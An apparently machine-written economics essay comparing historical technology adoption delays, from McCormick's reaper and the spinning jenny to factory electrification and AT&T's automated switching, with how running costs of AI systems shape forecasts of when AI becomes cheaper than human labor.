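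*Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah* reports David's results for the Midwest. From 1849 to 1853, a farm needed about 46 acres of wheat for a reaper to pay for itself. The average farm had 25, so a reaper cost it about 1.8 times what it saved. Over the next four years, the gap between the acreage needed and the average shrank from 21 acres to 5. That puts the ratio of cost to savings at about 1.2, a fall of roughly 10% a year. Much of that fall came from higher wages. According to Rhodes (2016), in *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper*, David argued that railroad building had raised the price of labor relative to the price of reapers.

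A threshold can also explain why sales surge after decades of little interest. Imagine 100 farms, of which 10 have more than 60 acres of grain, 15 have between 45 and 60, 45 have between 30 and 45, and the rest have less. If the threshold drops from 60 acres to 45, the number of farms that gain from a reaper rises from 10 to 25. If it drops by another 15 acres, the number rises to 70. Pomfret found this pattern in Ontario, where changes in wages or farm size that had previously made little difference suddenly had a large effect.

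### Shared reapers and better reapers

Olmstead objected that farmers didn't have to own a reaper alone. He sampled the sales ledgers of Cyrus McCormick's company, the leading manufacturer, and found that two or more people had jointly bought 24% of the reapers sold in 1854 and 23% of those sold in 1859. Owners also cut their neighbors' grain for a fee. According to an 1849 advertisement, many buyers had earned back the price in one year this way. *Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah* cites a charge of 50 to 75 cents an acre in 1852. At that rate, a farmer with 25 acres could have his whole harvest cut for $12.50 to $18.75, while a reaper cost $120 to $155 in the region.

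A farmer who hires a reaper pays by the acre, so the threshold no longer applies. How much this mattered depended on how easily a reaper could move between farms. Pomfret found no evidence that farmers shared or rented reapers in Ontario between 1850 and 1870, and he thinks the layout of farms and the terrain made it difficult. Neighbors' grain also ripens at about the same time, so one machine can serve only a few farms.

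Olmstead's other objection was that David had treated the reaper as a finished invention. The machines of the 1830s were heavy, crude and unreliable. Rhodes reports that McCormick sold two reapers in 1840 and later admitted they weren't very useful, and that Hussey's sales collapsed the same year after his attempts to improve his machine made it worse. Farmers who refused those reapers were waiting for a machine that worked well enough, not for a lower price, so part of the 20-year delay should be counted as time before the reaper could do the job.

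Pomfret tried to separate the causes of the reaper's spread in Ontario by comparing the threshold farm size with the whole range of farm sizes instead of the average. He found that better design contributed most, followed by larger grain acreages, with wages and machine prices last. An important improvement was the self-raking reaper, which needed one operator instead of two. David had ranked wages and machine prices first, and Pomfret attributes the disagreement to David's use of average farm size, which doesn't show how many farms lie just below the threshold.

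The threshold also depends heavily on how long a reaper lasted and what interest the farmer paid, neither of which anyone recorded well. Olmstead cites an Illinois farming society that assumed a reaper would last five years, and a manufacturer whose credit terms implied 29% interest. On these figures, the threshold in the invented example rises from 34 acres to 90. Pomfret estimates that a reaper could cut only around 110 acres in a season, so very few farmers could have justified owning one alone on those terms.

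Estimates made at the time often overstated the savings. One calculation from 1851 assumed that a reaper would replace 12 men at $1.50 a day each, saving $18 a day and paying for itself in under two weeks of cutting. *Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah* points out that the calculation relied on a yield farmers got in only three years out of ten and ignored time lost to breakdowns.

### The spinning jenny in England and France

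The spinning jenny, invented in England in the 1760s, let one person spin many threads at once. Allen (2009) argues in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature* that it was profitable in Britain but not in France or India, because British wages were unusually high compared with the price of equipment.

In Allen's calculation, a spinning jenny cost about 134 days of a spinner's pay in England and about 311 in France. It cut 100 days of spinning to about 33, lasted ten years and needed repairs costing a tenth of its price each year. An English buyer therefore earned a return of about 38% a year, while a French buyer earned 2.5%, which was less than the cost of borrowing.

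If we assume that the buyer borrowed at 10%, these figures give a yearly cost of 69 days' pay in England and 115 in France for the loan, repairs and remaining labor, compared with 100 for the old method. The cost ratio was therefore about 0.7 in England, which had no parity lag, and 1.15 in France, where the same machine was slightly too expensive. By around 1790, England had about 20,000 jennies and France about 900.

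*Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution* (Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese, 2011) accepts that spinners would buy a jenny if its return exceeded the interest rate, but disputes how Allen calculated the return. Allen assumes that a spinner with a jenny makes the same amount of yarn in less time. The paper finds that the jenny was profitable in France too if the spinner worked as long as before and sold the extra yarn.

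With Allen's inputs, a French spinner who kept working 100 days a year and tripled her output at the old price would gain 200 days' pay a year, rather than save 67. Her return would be above 50%. Yarn prices would fall if every spinner did this, so the true return was probably lower. But if it stayed above the interest rate, cost can't explain why France had so few jennies.

An employer can likewise use AI to get more work done instead of doing the same work with fewer people. In that case, comparing the costs of AI and human labor on existing tasks is a poor way to judge whether AI is worth buying.

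Allen also makes the broader claim that inventors developed the jenny in Britain because the savings would repay the cost of development only there. If he is right, high wages would bring forward both the capability date and parity. AI developers have a similar incentive to work first on highly paid jobs, such as software engineering.

### Solar power

Solar panels took much longer than the reaper to match the cost of the alternative after they first worked. Bell Laboratories demonstrated a practical silicon solar cell in 1954. In the mid-1970s, panels still cost about $100 per watt of capacity in recent dollars. A watt of capacity in a sunny place generates about 2 kilowatt-hours a year, or 50 over 25 years, so each kilowatt-hour cost about $2 before interest and installation. Even if conventional power cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, solar power cost at least 20 times as much.

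By 2019 the price had fallen to about 40 cents per watt, or roughly 12% a year. Engineers usually relate the fall to total production instead of time:

cost = first cost × (cumulative production)^(−b)

With b at about 0.32, the cost drops by 20% each time cumulative production doubles. A tenfold fall in cost takes about ten doublings, or more than 1,000 times as much cumulative production. Someone had to buy those panels before they were competitive. The early buyers were satellite builders and owners of remote equipment, who had no cheap alternative. Later, governments subsidized purchases by ordinary households. These purchases helped lower the cost sooner for everyone else, much as laboratories and other buyers with urgent work do now by paying for the most expensive AI.

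If costs fell 12% a year, a 20-fold cost gap would take about 23 years to close. Solar power took closer to 40 years, from the mid-1970s, to compete with new fossil-fuel plants in sunny places. Interest and installation made up much of its cost and fell more slowly than panel prices. The cost of checking AI work could similarly keep AI more expensive than human labor for longer.

### Tractors and the wage of the person with the horses

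It took about 40 years from 1910 for half of American farms to have a tractor. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, Manuelli and Seshadri argue that most of this time passed before tractors were worth buying, though economists often treated it as a delay after that point. In their model, farmers buy a tractor as soon as it pays, with no delay from ignorance, habit or lack of credit. The model still reproduces the slow spread, because early tractors were poor and labor was cheap.

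The wage matters because horses need more labor than a tractor does. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a field takes one day of work with a tractor that costs $4 to use, or three days with horses that cost $1. At a wage of $1 a day, the tractor costs $5 including wages and the horses cost $4. At $3 a day, the tractor costs $7 and the horses cost $10, so the tractor is now cheaper even though its own price hasn't changed. An earlier version of *Frictionless technology diffusion* also accounts for the price of horses and mules, because the old method was more attractive when the animals were cheap.

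Tractors improved over the same period. Gross finds that farmers hardly used them before the late 1910s and that early models could do only a few kinds of work. A farmer who bought one still had to keep horses for the other jobs, so he paid for both. An AI agent that can do most but not all of a job creates a similar problem if the employer still has to pay a full salary for the rest.

Other evidence suggests that some farmers waited even after a tractor would have paid. The historian Sally Clarke found that in 1929 many more farms in the Corn Belt were large enough to profit from a tractor than had one. A shortage of credit, or fear of debt when crop prices could collapse, may have held those farmers back. Manuelli and Seshadri's model shows that prices, wages and quality are enough to explain the national pattern, but not that every farmer bought a tractor as soon as it paid.

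Rising wages will do much less than falling AI prices to make AI as cheap as human labor. If wages rise 3% a year, they take 37 years to triple. If the price of a given AI capability falls fivefold a year, it drops to a third in about eight months.

### Electric motors and the design of the factory

Paul David also wrote the best-known account of a delay caused by reorganization, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). According to a History News Network summary, light bulbs were available by 1879 and generating stations were running in New York and London by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have seen little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half by 1920. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of manufacturers in North Carolina, puts the national share at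 80% by 1930.

A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine. It turned long shafts that ran through the building, and leather belts carried the motion to each machine. Owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep them close to the engine. When an owner replaced just the engine with one large electric motor, he saved some fuel but ran the factory the same way.

The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces this change between 1880 and 1930. Electric drive reduced the energy needed to run the machines, but Devine considers the rise in output from the same equipment and labor more important. Without shared drive shafts, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the others, and use single-story buildings.

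To get those gains, an owner had to redesign the building and the work in it. The BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?* adds that workers gained more control over their machines, so firms had to recruit, train and pay them differently. Owners also didn't want to scrap equipment that still worked.

Factory owners' reluctance to replace working steam engines could be rational. In an invented example, an old steam engine costs $1,000 a year in coal and repairs, while an electric system costs $700 a year to run and another $500 a year to pay off. Keeping the old engine saves its owner $200 a year. But someone building a new factory has to buy one system or the other. If a new steam engine costs as much to run as the old one and $400 a year to pay off, steam comes to $1,400 a year and electricity is cheaper. Electricity therefore reached cost parity with steam in new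 factories before it did in old ones, and the average age of the country's factories affected how fast it spread.

Running costs changed as well. The BBC notes that electricity became cheaper and more reliable, and that American labor became more expensive when new laws limited immigration. So it is hard to say how much of the 40 years from the first power stations to the halfway point was due to reorganization alone. David believed that computers would follow a similar course. He made the comparison again in a 1999 conference paper, *Understanding the Digital Economy's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, while economists were still debating why computers had raised measured productivity so little.

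### AT&T's telephone operators

Of these cases, telephone switching is the closest to a benchmark task. An operator heard the number a caller wanted and plugged a cord into the right socket. Operators once made up more than half of the workforce at AT&T, the largest American company for most of the 20th century. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, studied why the company took so long to automate switching. Inventors had a mechanical switch in the 1880s, but AT&T didn't begin installing automatic switching until the late 1910s, and it finished the last conversion nearly a century after the invention.

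Feigenbaum and Gross find that AT&T was slow to automate telephone switching mainly because switching was closely tied to almost everything else the company did. The usual reasons for slow adoption don't fit well, since AT&T had plenty of capital, knew about the technology and made its own equipment. Operators answered questions, kept records for billing and dealt with calls that went wrong. Without them, AT&T needed telephones with dials, a consistent system of numbers, new ways to bill for calls, and customers who knew how to dial. It could automate only after adapting the company and the switches to each other.

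Feigenbaum and Gross found that automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets, so it spread as the technology improved or service areas grew. One reason is that connecting calls by hand gets harder as a network grows. A town with 100 telephones has 4,950 possible pairs of callers, while a city with 10,000 has about 50 million. As with the reaper, automatic switching was profitable for large users decades before it was for small ones.

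Feigenbaum and Gross's *Answering the Call of Automation* reports that AT&T mechanized more than half of the American telephone network between 1920 and 1940, eliminating most operators' jobs. The national transition took decades, but a city could lose most of these jobs soon after its exchange changed over. Automation that is slow nationally can therefore still be very sudden for particular groups of workers.

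AT&T may also have been slower to automate than a typical employer because it had little competition. A company independent of AT&T ran the first automatic exchange, which opened in La Porte, Indiana, in 1892.

### How long each delay lasted

The table gives rough figures for each case. The last row adds the ARC-AGI puzzles, starting from the expensive setting of OpenAI's o3.

| Case | Starting cost ratio | Yearly fall | Years to parity | Years from parity to majority use |
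|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaper, average Midwestern farm | 1.8 around 1851 | 10% | About 24 from first sale | No reliable count |
| Jenny, England | 0.7 | Not needed | 0 | No reliable count |
| Jenny, France (Allen) | 1.15 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Solar panels | 20 or more in the mid-1970s | 12% | About 40 | Not reached |
| Tractor | Above 1 on most farms in 1910 | Unknown | Up to 40, depending on the farm | Short, if Manuelli and Seshadri are right |
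| Factory electricity | Unknown | Unknown | About 40 for both delays together | Included in the 40 |
| Telephone switching, large cities | Unknown | Unknown | About 30, including reorganization | About 20 |
| AI on ARC-AGI puzzles | 900 | At least 98% | Under 2 | Not applicable |

The 24-year figure for the reaper assumes that its ratio kept falling by 10% a year after the mid-1850s, and it includes the years when the machine didn't work well. The telephone row covers the late 1880s to the late 1910s, and then the years until about 1940, when more than half of the network was automatic. Several gaps exist because nobody recorded what the old method cost.

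Except for solar panels, none of the older machines started out costing many times more than what they replaced. They took a long time to reach cost parity because their costs fell slowly. A machine that costs 1.8 times as much as what it replaces takes about six years to reach parity if its cost falls 10% a year. If its cost falls fivefold a year, the low end of what Gundlach and colleagues found for AI, it takes four and a half months.

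### Where software is different

McCormick's company had to build every reaper it sold. It made more than 5,000 in 1859, and according to Rhodes it didn't pass 100,000 a year until 1889. A developer can copy a finished AI model to every data center it uses within hours, but each copy needs chips to run on, and companies have to manufacture those one by one.

The buyer of an AI agent also needs little new equipment. Tokens are priced like hired reaping, at so much per acre, so a small firm pays the same rate as a large one and has no expensive machine standing idle. But a threshold can return if the agent takes a lot of work to set up:

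threshold jobs = cost of setting up / saving on each job

In the bookkeeping example, a correct, checked set of monthly accounts cost $160 with an agent and $300 with the bookkeeper. If connecting the agent to the restaurant's bank, suppliers and payroll cost $10,000, the owner would need about 71 sets, or six years, to recover the money. Even if tokens were free, the owner would need 56 sets. An accounting firm with 100 similar restaurants could recover the $10,000 in a month if one setup worked for all of them. Small employers will therefore probably get agents through firms that spread the setup cost over many customers, as small farmers got reapers through their neighbors.

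AI also improves much faster than the older machines did. A farmer who bought one of the badly made reapers of 1847 had to keep using it or buy another, but a firm that pays by the token can change models next month. Rapid improvement can still delay adoption when setup is expensive, because an employer who expects next year's agent to need far less supervision may put off redesigning an office around this year's.

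### Where reorganization would still take time

AT&T's experience is a reason for caution about forecasts based on separate tasks. METR's tests, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring, resemble the operator's task of plugging a cord into a socket. But employees also do many things that aren't in their job descriptions. The restaurant's bookkeeper may know which supplier tends to bill twice and notice when the takings look wrong. If an agent does the accounts, someone has to take over that work or write it down so that the agent can do it. The owner first has to find out what the bookkeeper did, and cheaper tokens don't speed that up.

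Unlike electric motors, agents could do some of this reorganizing themselves. An agent can read old emails to learn how an office works, write the missing instructions and connect programs that weren't designed to work together. This would shorten the delay caused by reorganizing. But people would still have to agree on who is responsible for mistakes, and some of what employees know isn't in any document an agent could read.

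New companies can avoid much of the delay, as new factories did when they installed electric motors from the start. A bookkeeping firm that begins with AI agents has no old routines to replace and no staff to retrain. If it charges restaurants $200 for accounts that cost it $160 to prepare, the owners can switch bookkeepers without reorganizing their own businesses. Adoption would then depend less on how fast existing employers change than on how fast new firms take their customers.

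## How forecasts of automation treat running costs

Early forecasts of when AI would be able to do nearly all human work focused on the cost of training it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, for example, estimated the computation that training would require from comparisons with the human brain and evolution. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, used Cotra's estimates to argue that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year. If he was right, running costs would not delay automation, because AI would be cheap and plentiful as soon as it worked.

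### The many-copies argument

The argument works because training a model takes far more computation than any single use of it. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, while generating a token takes about two. The computation used to train a model on 20 trillion tokens (an invented figure) would therefore be enough to generate 60 trillion. If training took three months, the same chips could then run about 220,000 agents at once, each generating 35 tokens a second. This estimate ignores the chips' memory limits. Karnofsky's total is much higher because Cotra's estimates imply far more training computation relative to the computation needed to run the system.

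Ord's GovAI report *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) explains how inference scaling weakens the argument. If a new model needs 100 times as much inference for each task, the same chips can do only 1% as many tasks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had estimated that a developer could run "millions" of copies of a new model on the chips that trained it. A hundredfold increase in inference per task would cut that to tens of thousands, or make each copy 100 times slower.

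Each tenfold increase in inference can also make a task up to ten times as expensive, so the first human-level systems might cost more than human workers. On the older view, the developer of such systems would sell their work at a large profit, buy more chips and run more copies. Ord expects high running costs to slow that cycle, which could give governments and safety researchers time to study the systems before they transform the economy.

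The effect of extra inference depends on where developers use it. They could let a model reason for a long time inside the laboratory, then train a new model to reach the same answers directly. The developer would pay for the long reasoning once, and users would get a cheaper system. Ord thinks this route could bring very capable AI sooner, but he doesn't predict whether it will dominate.

### When building the system was the main expense

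Computer vision was the subject of the first detailed study to make cost decide which work AI would take over. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, identified 420 visual tasks in a US government database of jobs, such as checking products for defects. They asked people who knew each task how accurate a worker has to be, and estimated the cost of a system that would match that accuracy:

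total cost = building + data + training + five years of maintenance, retraining and running

A task was worth automating if this cost came to less than a firm would pay its staff to do the task over the same five years.

The study's example is a bakery where five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year, spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients, at a cost of roughly $14,000 a year. The study assumes that a vision system costs $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. Over five years, at a 5% discount rate, the system costs about $2.9 million in today's money, while the time the bakers spend checking is worth about $65,000. Even if data and computing were free, a firm would need around 220 bakers to break even.

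Running cost hardly matters in this example. The study uses a chip rental price of 34 cents an hour and assumes that the system uses the chip 85% of the time, which comes to 40 cents for each hour of human work it replaces. The bakery would pay $240 a year, less than 2% of what the bakers' checking costs. The $240 is an upper bound, because the chip could classify almost 14,000 images a second.

Svanberg and colleagues found that 23% of the wages American businesses paid for vision tasks went to work that was worth automating. Vision tasks accounted for only 1.6% of all wages, so the work worth automating accounted for about 0.4%. Changing one cost assumption at a time raised the 23% share to at most 33%. With free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the share rose to 49%. Most firms do so little of any one task that they couldn't recover even the cost of the small team. If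 a single system could serve the whole economy, the share would be 88%.

The study also simulated how the share of vision work worth automating would grow from 2022 as systems got cheaper. If total costs fell by 50% a year, the share would reach half by 2026, but people would still have the advantage in some tasks in 2042. If costs fell by 10% a year, the share would still be below half in 2042. Progress is slow because tasks differ so much in value that some wouldn't justify a $1,000 system and others would justify one that cost over $100 million. The bakery's system would have to become 44 times cheaper, which would take five and a half years if costs fell by 50% a year, 17 years at 20% and 36 years at 10%.

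The cost of a given AI capability has fallen faster than any of these rates, since even a fivefold yearly fall is a drop of 80%. But most of the bakery's cost is engineering, which doesn't get cheaper just because computation does. Svanberg and colleagues expected the slowest-falling part of the cost to determine how fast the total cost falls.

### How general models changed the calculation

These dates are now mainly of historical interest, because many firms no longer need to build a system of their own. A baker can send a photograph to a general model that someone else has trained. Suppose the bakery sends 200 photographs a day for 300 days a year, and each takes 1,500 input tokens and 50 output tokens. At Claude Fable 5.2's list prices, this would cost $840 a year. That is 3.5 times the running cost in the study, but the bakery avoids an engineering bill of nearly $3 million. (A baker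 would still have to take the photographs, which might take as long as looking at the ingredients.)

Svanberg and colleagues thought general models were unlikely to replace specialized ones entirely, partly because developers wouldn't have the right data. In one of their case studies, a manufacturer wanted software to identify its own spare parts from customers' photographs. A general model won't have learned the whole catalog in training, but the manufacturer may now be able to include the relevant pages with each request. It would then pay for those tokens every time, instead of paying once to train a specialized model. General models therefore lower the fixed cost of automation partly by raising the running cost.

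*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a 2026 follow-up by several of the same researchers, accounts for firms automating only part of a task. The last few points of accuracy cost much more than the first, so a firm may save the most by using AI for part of the work and people for the rest. The paper estimates that AI with a small amount of specialized training replaces 80% of the labor in sorting images into two categories, and AI with more training replaces 91%. With 500 categories, the figures are 35% and 75%.

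If each firm has to develop its own system, the paper estimates that work earning 10.8% of the pay for vision tasks is worth automating, including 2.4 percentage points from full automation. If one system serves the whole economy, the share rises to 99.6%, including 95.8 points from full automation. The paper concludes that partial automation is often the best long-run choice, but by its own estimates partial automation contributes only 3.8 points when all firms share a system. The 10.8% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 23% because the two studies estimate the cost of accuracy differently.

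Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, by members of the 2024 team, describes automation in two phases. Firms first automate the tasks that are already worth automating, then automate the rest once new business models or much lower costs make it worthwhile. Selling the use of a general model by the token is one such business model.

### Epoch AI's model of the whole economy

Running cost has an explicit place in *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could change the world economy. An imaginary planner divides the world's computing power between training better AI and running what already exists. For each task that AI can do, the number of "digital workers" is:

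digital workers = computation available to run them / computation one worker needs

By default, a digital worker needs 10¹⁵ operations a year for the easiest task and 10²⁴ for the hardest. The lower figure is based on early software for reading printed characters, and the higher one on an estimate for the human brain with some allowance for inefficiency. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 3 × 10²² operations a year, so one worker on the hardest task would need about 33 H100s. Renting them at the late-November price of $2.95 an hour each would cost about $860,000 a year.

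This requirement is extremely uncertain. The next table shows how long it would take for AI that can do the hardest task to become as cheap as an employee paid $100,000, if it arrived at today's chip prices. The low and high rows combine the ends of the ranges in *GATE*.

| Operations per worker per year | H100 chips | Yearly rent | Wait if cost falls 5-fold a year | Wait if cost falls 13-fold a year |
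|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ (low) | 0.003 | $86 | None | None |
| 10²⁴ (default) | 33 | $860,000 | 16 months | 10 months |
| 10²⁸ (high) | 333,000 | $8.6 billion | 7.1 years | 4.4 years |

But on the model's default assumptions, AI wouldn't reach that level until much later. The model takes the training required for full automation, 10³⁶·⁵ effective operations, from Cotra's report. That figure, which also counts improvements in software, is about 60 billion times the largest training run at the start of 2025. If the largest run grew fivefold a year, the rate Ord gives for 2020 to 2024, reaching it would take about 15 years. By then, chips and software would have improved so much that running a digital worker would be cheap. The computation needed for training could run 3 trillion such workers for a year, so the many-copies argument is in effect built into the default settings.

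Running cost matters more to somewho expects very capable AI soon, because chips and software would have less time to improve before it arrives. The amount of training required is also uncertain. At fivefold growth, the date of full automation would move by about 11 years from one end of the model's range to the other.

### Buying a capability early

*GATE* also includes a version of inference scaling, which lets a model do a task before it has had all the training the task requires. On the default settings, the price is:

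extra running computation = (training required / training received)²

A model with a tenth of the training required for a task needs 100 times as much computation to run. This increase can't exceed a factor of 100,000, so a model with less than about 1/316 of the required training can't do the task.

Suppose a fully trained model could do a job for $10,000 a year, a person costs $100,000, and training again grows fivefold a year. (The two costs are invented.)

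| Years since AI could first do the job | Share of required training | Yearly running cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/316 | $1 billion |
| 0.7 | 1/100 | $100 million |
| 2.1 | 1/10 | $1 million |
| 2.9 | About 1/3 | $100,000 |
| 3.6 | All | $10,000 |

These figures follow from the model's formula and aren't published results. Cheaper chips would shorten the wait.

Here the parity lag is almost three years, but inference scaling hasn't delayed the worker's replacement. Without it, AI couldn't do the job until year 3.6, about nine months after the date of parity in the table. The lag is long because inference scaling lets AI do the job so early. Ord compares a system that needs 100 times more inference with an equally capable one that doesn't, but what follows from this comparison is limited because the cheaper system might not exist until years later.

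*GATE* has no wages or prices, so it can't show employers waiting for AI to become cheaper than their staff. Running cost matters only because the planner has a limited amount of computing power. Adding digital workers to some tasks also raises output little if AI can't do the others. In one of the paper's examples, unlimited labor on a third of all tasks raises total output only 2.25-fold. Even so, according to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the model produced explosive growth sooner than its developers had expected.

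### The computing forecast behind AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how much computing power the leading company would have and how it would use it. In the first quarter of 2027, the company would have the equivalent of 7 million H100s and would use 6% of them to run 300,000 AI researchers, each thinking about 20 times as fast as a person.

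That is about 1.3 H100s for each AI researcher, or one H100 for every 15 researchers working at human speed. The default in *GATE* for the hardest task is 33 H100s per worker, about 500 times as many for each person replaced. The two figures are for different work in different years, but they show how little forecasters agree about running cost.

OpenAI's spending suggests that Dean's figure is too low. At the forecast's 2026 price of $20,000 for an H100-equivalent, spread over four years, an AI researcher costs about 76 cents an hour. OpenAI's research agents cost at least $38 an hour at list prices in August 2026. If computation made up about a third of that, as it did for OpenAI's paying customers in 2025, the agents cost about $13 an hour to run, 17 times the forecast's figure. The comparison is rough because agents differ in speed and in how much they accomplish in an hour.

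An error of that size would have little effect on the scenario's dates. Dean keeps the share of computing power for running AI researchers at 6% because a larger share would give the company more researchers than it could supply with chips for experiments. The share for experiments rises from 14% in early 2027 to 35% by the end of the year.

### What a hundredfold increase would change

Forecasts treat running cost as the limit on automation if they assume both that AI gets its ability from long reasoning at every use and that it has to replace millions of people to have the predicted effect. Forecasts that assume the ability comes from training, or that a few thousand expensive agents are enough, treat capability as the limit. A hundredfold increase in running cost can therefore be decisive in one forecast and unimportant in another.

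In Dean's forecast, higher running costs would reduce the number of AI systems doing research from 300,000 to 3,000. At 20 times human speed, those 3,000 would still do as much thinking as 60,000 people, far more than a laboratory employs. Running costs could still slow the cycle in which AI improves AI, as Tadepalli's simulations suggest, but they wouldn't stop the company from automating much of its own research.

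Replacing workers elsewhere would take much longer. In early 2027, the company uses 20% of its computing power to serve customers. If it used that share to run the same AI in the same way, it could match the thinking of 21 million people. If the AI cost a hundred times as much to run, it could match only 210,000. Capacity to run agents has recently grown 4.6-fold a year, and at that rate it would take about three years to reach 21 million again.

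The yearly running cost of the bakery's vision system would rise from $240 to $24,000, more than the bakery now pays its bakers to do the checking. No firm with similar wages could then save money by automating the task, however many bakers it had and however little the system cost to build. Svanberg and colleagues could treat running cost as minor only because small vision models are so cheap to run.

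The effect of a hundredfold increase in running costs on an ordinary employer depends on what the agent cost to begin with. If a run initially costs as much as a person, the increase delays parity by about two to three years when costs fall 5-fold to 13-fold a year. If a run initially costs 3% of what a person would, as in METR's tests, the increase makes it three times as expensive as a person and delays parity by only five to eight months at the same rates of decline.
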